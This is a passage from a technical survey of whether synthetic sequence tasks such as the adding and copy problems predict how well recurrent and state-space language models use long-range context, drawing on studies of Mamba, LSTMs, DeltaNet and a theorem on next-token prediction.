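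For ordinary text this measure should be close to 0 when $t$ is far from $T$. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu instead found high values when they took a Mamba model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, and tested it on 8,192. The first few tokens still strongly affected its output, and its perplexity rose beyond the training length. They attribute this to the model always starting from an empty state in training, so that it handles the states that arise late in a long text badly. Their best fix was to start some training sequences from the final state of another sequence. After 500 such updates, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000 tokens could process 128,000.

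*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) attributes the same breakdown to states so large that the model never learns to forget during training. The sum tasks would not reveal this fault, because they don't require a network to erase anything.

### Text that needs credit over a distance

Local evidence is so useful in text that a model can learn much of the language without any error signal passing back through time. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) tested this on a model whose state stores associations between pairs of its units. They trained it on translated sentences from the European Parliament. In one experiment they blocked the error from passing back to earlier steps through the state, while the state still carried information forward.

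The loss on English text shows what the model could still learn:

| Model | Loss on English |
|---|---|
| Prediction from the previous letter alone | 2.4 |
| Trained without backpropagation through time | 0.75–1.05 |
| Trained with it, English without a usable source sentence | about 0.65 |
| Trained with it, translating from Spanish | 0.36 |

Without backpropagation through time, the model still made between 77% and 94% of the improvement from 2.4 to 0.65, but it could no longer match concepts between languages. Even when given a source sentence to translate, it had a higher loss on the English than a model that ignores the source. Kosowski and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and did not adapt the design to this training method. Still, the results agree with those of Potter and Rhodes, whose one-step methods were only slightly worse on Wikipedia text but nearly useless at translation.

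A translation model gets a loss at every output token, but the information it needs lies a whole sentence back, and neighbouring words can only partly replace it. In that respect translation is closer to the adding problem than ordinary text prediction is. Unlike the adding problem, though, translation gives the model dozens of such dependencies per sentence to learn from, many of them at short lags.

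### A theorem in favour of next-token prediction

Measurements so far suggest that next-token prediction gives a weak incentive to learn long-range structure. A weak incentive can still be enough if training fully minimizes the prediction loss. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a result of this kind for recurrent networks in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*.

Their proof uses a distinguisher, a small recurrent network that reads a text up to some point and the next $k$ tokens, and outputs 1 if it notices a fault, for example an error in a calculation. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for real ones, averaged over all positions in the text. The argument has three steps:

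1. Suppose that a distinguisher has an advantage of $\alpha$ against a language model. Divide the text into blocks of $k$ tokens, multiply the model's probability of every block that the distinguisher flags by $e^{-\alpha}$, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. This lowers the model's average loss per token by at least $\alpha^2/4k$.
2. A somewhat larger recurrent network can carry out both the original model's computation and this correction.
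3. Train the best possible network of one size and the best possible network of the next size up. If the larger one has a loss less than $\epsilon^2/4k$ below that of the smaller one, no distinguisher can have an advantage above $\epsilon$ against the smaller one, because the correction would then have produced a larger drop.

Nobody needs to know what the distinguisher tests for. If the first size is drawn at random from a large enough range, trying two sizes is enough with probability at least 90%. The network's size has to grow with $k$, $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the distinguisher, but not with the length of the document.

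The theorem's main assumption is that training finds the lowest loss that a network of the given size can reach. Gradient descent does not guarantee this, and the adding problem shows that it can fail to find good weights even when they exist. The theorem also covers only distinguishers that are recurrent networks of limited size and running time and that examine $k$ tokens at a time. The network's size grows moderately with $k$, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially.

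The incentive to avoid long-range errors is also weak. For $k = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss has to be accurate to 0.000025 nats (0.000036 bits) per token. The largest gap between Pulver and Lyu's networks of the same size was several hundred times that. A text model could therefore come very close to the best possible loss and still make long-range errors that a simple checker would catch.

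The guarantee is weaker still for a task with one answer at the end. Take a document of 499 random digits followed by the last digit of their sum. A network that guesses this final digit is wrong 90% of the time, but only at one position in 500, so a checker's average advantage is 0.9/500, or 0.0018. Ruling out such a network requires $\epsilon$ to be smaller than 0.0018. The bound on network size contains the factor $1/\epsilon^4$, which is about 100 billion at that value. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the bound does not depend on the length of the document, but a longer document with a single answer requires a smaller $\epsilon$.

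### Do synthetic scores predict text scores?

The most direct way to find out is to train the same architectures on both. Chandar, Sankar and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for Modelling Long-term Dependencies*, compared ten recurrent networks on variants of the copy task, on images read pixel by pixel in a shuffled order, and on predicting characters in the Penn Treebank. They did not include the adding problem. Seven of the networks have scores on both text and images:

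| Network | Text, bits per character | Shuffled images, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.45 | 92.4 |
| Non-saturating unit (their own design) | 1.47 | 95.4 |
| LSTM | 1.48 | 89.9 |
| LSTM with only a forget gate | 1.48 | 91.9 |
| LSTM, chrono start | 1.51 | 88.4 |
| Gated orthogonal network | 1.53 | 87.0 |
| Unitary network | 1.77 | 94.5 |

The unitary network solved the copy task within a few hundred updates, faster than any other network, and came second on the images, but it was by far the worst on text. It also did badly on two variants of the copy task that require a network to select what to keep. It struggled when the delay varied from one sequence to the next, and it was the only network that failed to learn the version in which the symbols were scattered among noise.

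The other six networks rank in nearly the same order on images and text, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Including the unitary network lowers the correlation to 0.38. One synthetic score can therefore be a fair guide when comparing similar designs, but a poor one when a design is specialised for the synthetic task.

Chandar and colleagues concluded that text prediction does not require very long memory. Chrono initialisation worked better when they set the expected longest lag to 50 rather than 150, and their own network improved when they let its memory fade. However, they truncated the backward pass after 150 characters, so the networks could hardly have learned to use longer memory.

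*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the question. They tested 21 small architectures on six synthetic tasks: three kinds of recall, copying selected tokens, compressing a sequence into one vector, and memorising fixed facts. They also trained more than 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Among successive versions of Hyena, a network based on long convolutions, those with higher average scores on the synthetic tasks had lower perplexity on text at every training budget. The same was true when they compared Mamba with a hybrid of Mamba and attention.

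Poli and colleagues also report that the relation between task scores and perplexity is noisier across different families of architecture, where a prediction would be most useful. Memorisation scores showed no relation to perplexity, perhaps because the architectures hardly differed on that task. The ranking of architectures on text also depends on how the text is split. Attention-based models did clearly worse than the alternatives when it was split into single bytes instead of word pieces. None of the six tasks is a sum, so the study offers no evidence about the adding problem. The tasks that did predict perplexity mostly involve retrieving a stored item, which a sum task never requires.

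That distinction may explain some opposite results. In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) trained single-layer networks on synthetic tasks, and language models of about 210 million weights on web text. In one synthetic task, the network receives a series of rearrangements of five objects and must output their combined effect after each one. Like a digit sum, this task requires the network to update its state exactly at every step, but the order of the inputs matters and the loss is computed at every step.

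| Network | Recall, copying and compression, average | Combining rearrangements | Perplexity on web text | Finding one planted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, units interact in blocks of four | 92.4% | 88.2% | 20.4 | 27.5% |
| LSTM | 91.6% | 100% | 31.6 | 23.0% |
| DeltaProduct | 91.1% | 14.0% | 17.2 | 99.0% |
| DeltaNet | 88.9% | 14.0% | 16.6 | 99.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 84.4% | 26.1% | 18.7 | 28.5% |

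The two networks with the best average scores on the synthetic tasks have the worst perplexities. DeltaNet, which stores pairs of keys and values and overwrites old pairs with new ones, is the best text model and finds a planted fact almost perfectly (guessing gives 25%), but it mostly fails at combining rearrangements. Dubinin and colleagues argue that perplexity mainly measures how well a model handles local patterns and retrieves earlier associations, and that few tokens in web text depend on a state that the model has to keep up to date. They expect such a state to matter more in program code and in long documents that follow the same characters or objects.

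The LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed to hold a few values precisely, is still among the best networks at doing so, but it makes poor use of long text, where a model has to hold many loosely related facts and find the right one. More memory capacity doesn't always improve text prediction either. *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2024) gave a Transformer with a recurrent memory a larger capacity than its predecessor, but the two performed similarly at predicting Wikipedia text.

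### What developers test now

Average perplexity is a doubtful measure of memory. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reviews several studies in which a model's perplexity on long texts did not correlate with how well it understood them. The two did correlate when researchers computed perplexity only over the tokens that depend on distant context. This fits the arithmetic at the start of the section, because rare long-range dependencies barely affect an average over all tokens.

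Developers therefore test long-range memory separately, usually with retrieval. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured perplexity at each position and also tested models on copying, on finding a passkey hidden in filler text, and on BABILong, a set of questions about facts scattered through long texts. Dubinin and colleagues also tested whether a model could detect a faulty anagram or tell a regular sequence from a random one. Sums remain in use mainly for studying training methods, as in *ParaRNN*, which includes the adding problem alongside its language experiments.

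Retrieval tests have their own problems. *CoPE* (2026), which proposes a change to how Transformers encode position, reports that all the methods it compared were almost perfect on two standard retrieval tests at lengths of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, although they differed considerably on realistic tasks. On another test, which involves looking up numbers, every method stayed at about 35% whether the context had 8,000 or 256,000 tokens, whereas the adding problem gets harder as the sequence gets longer.
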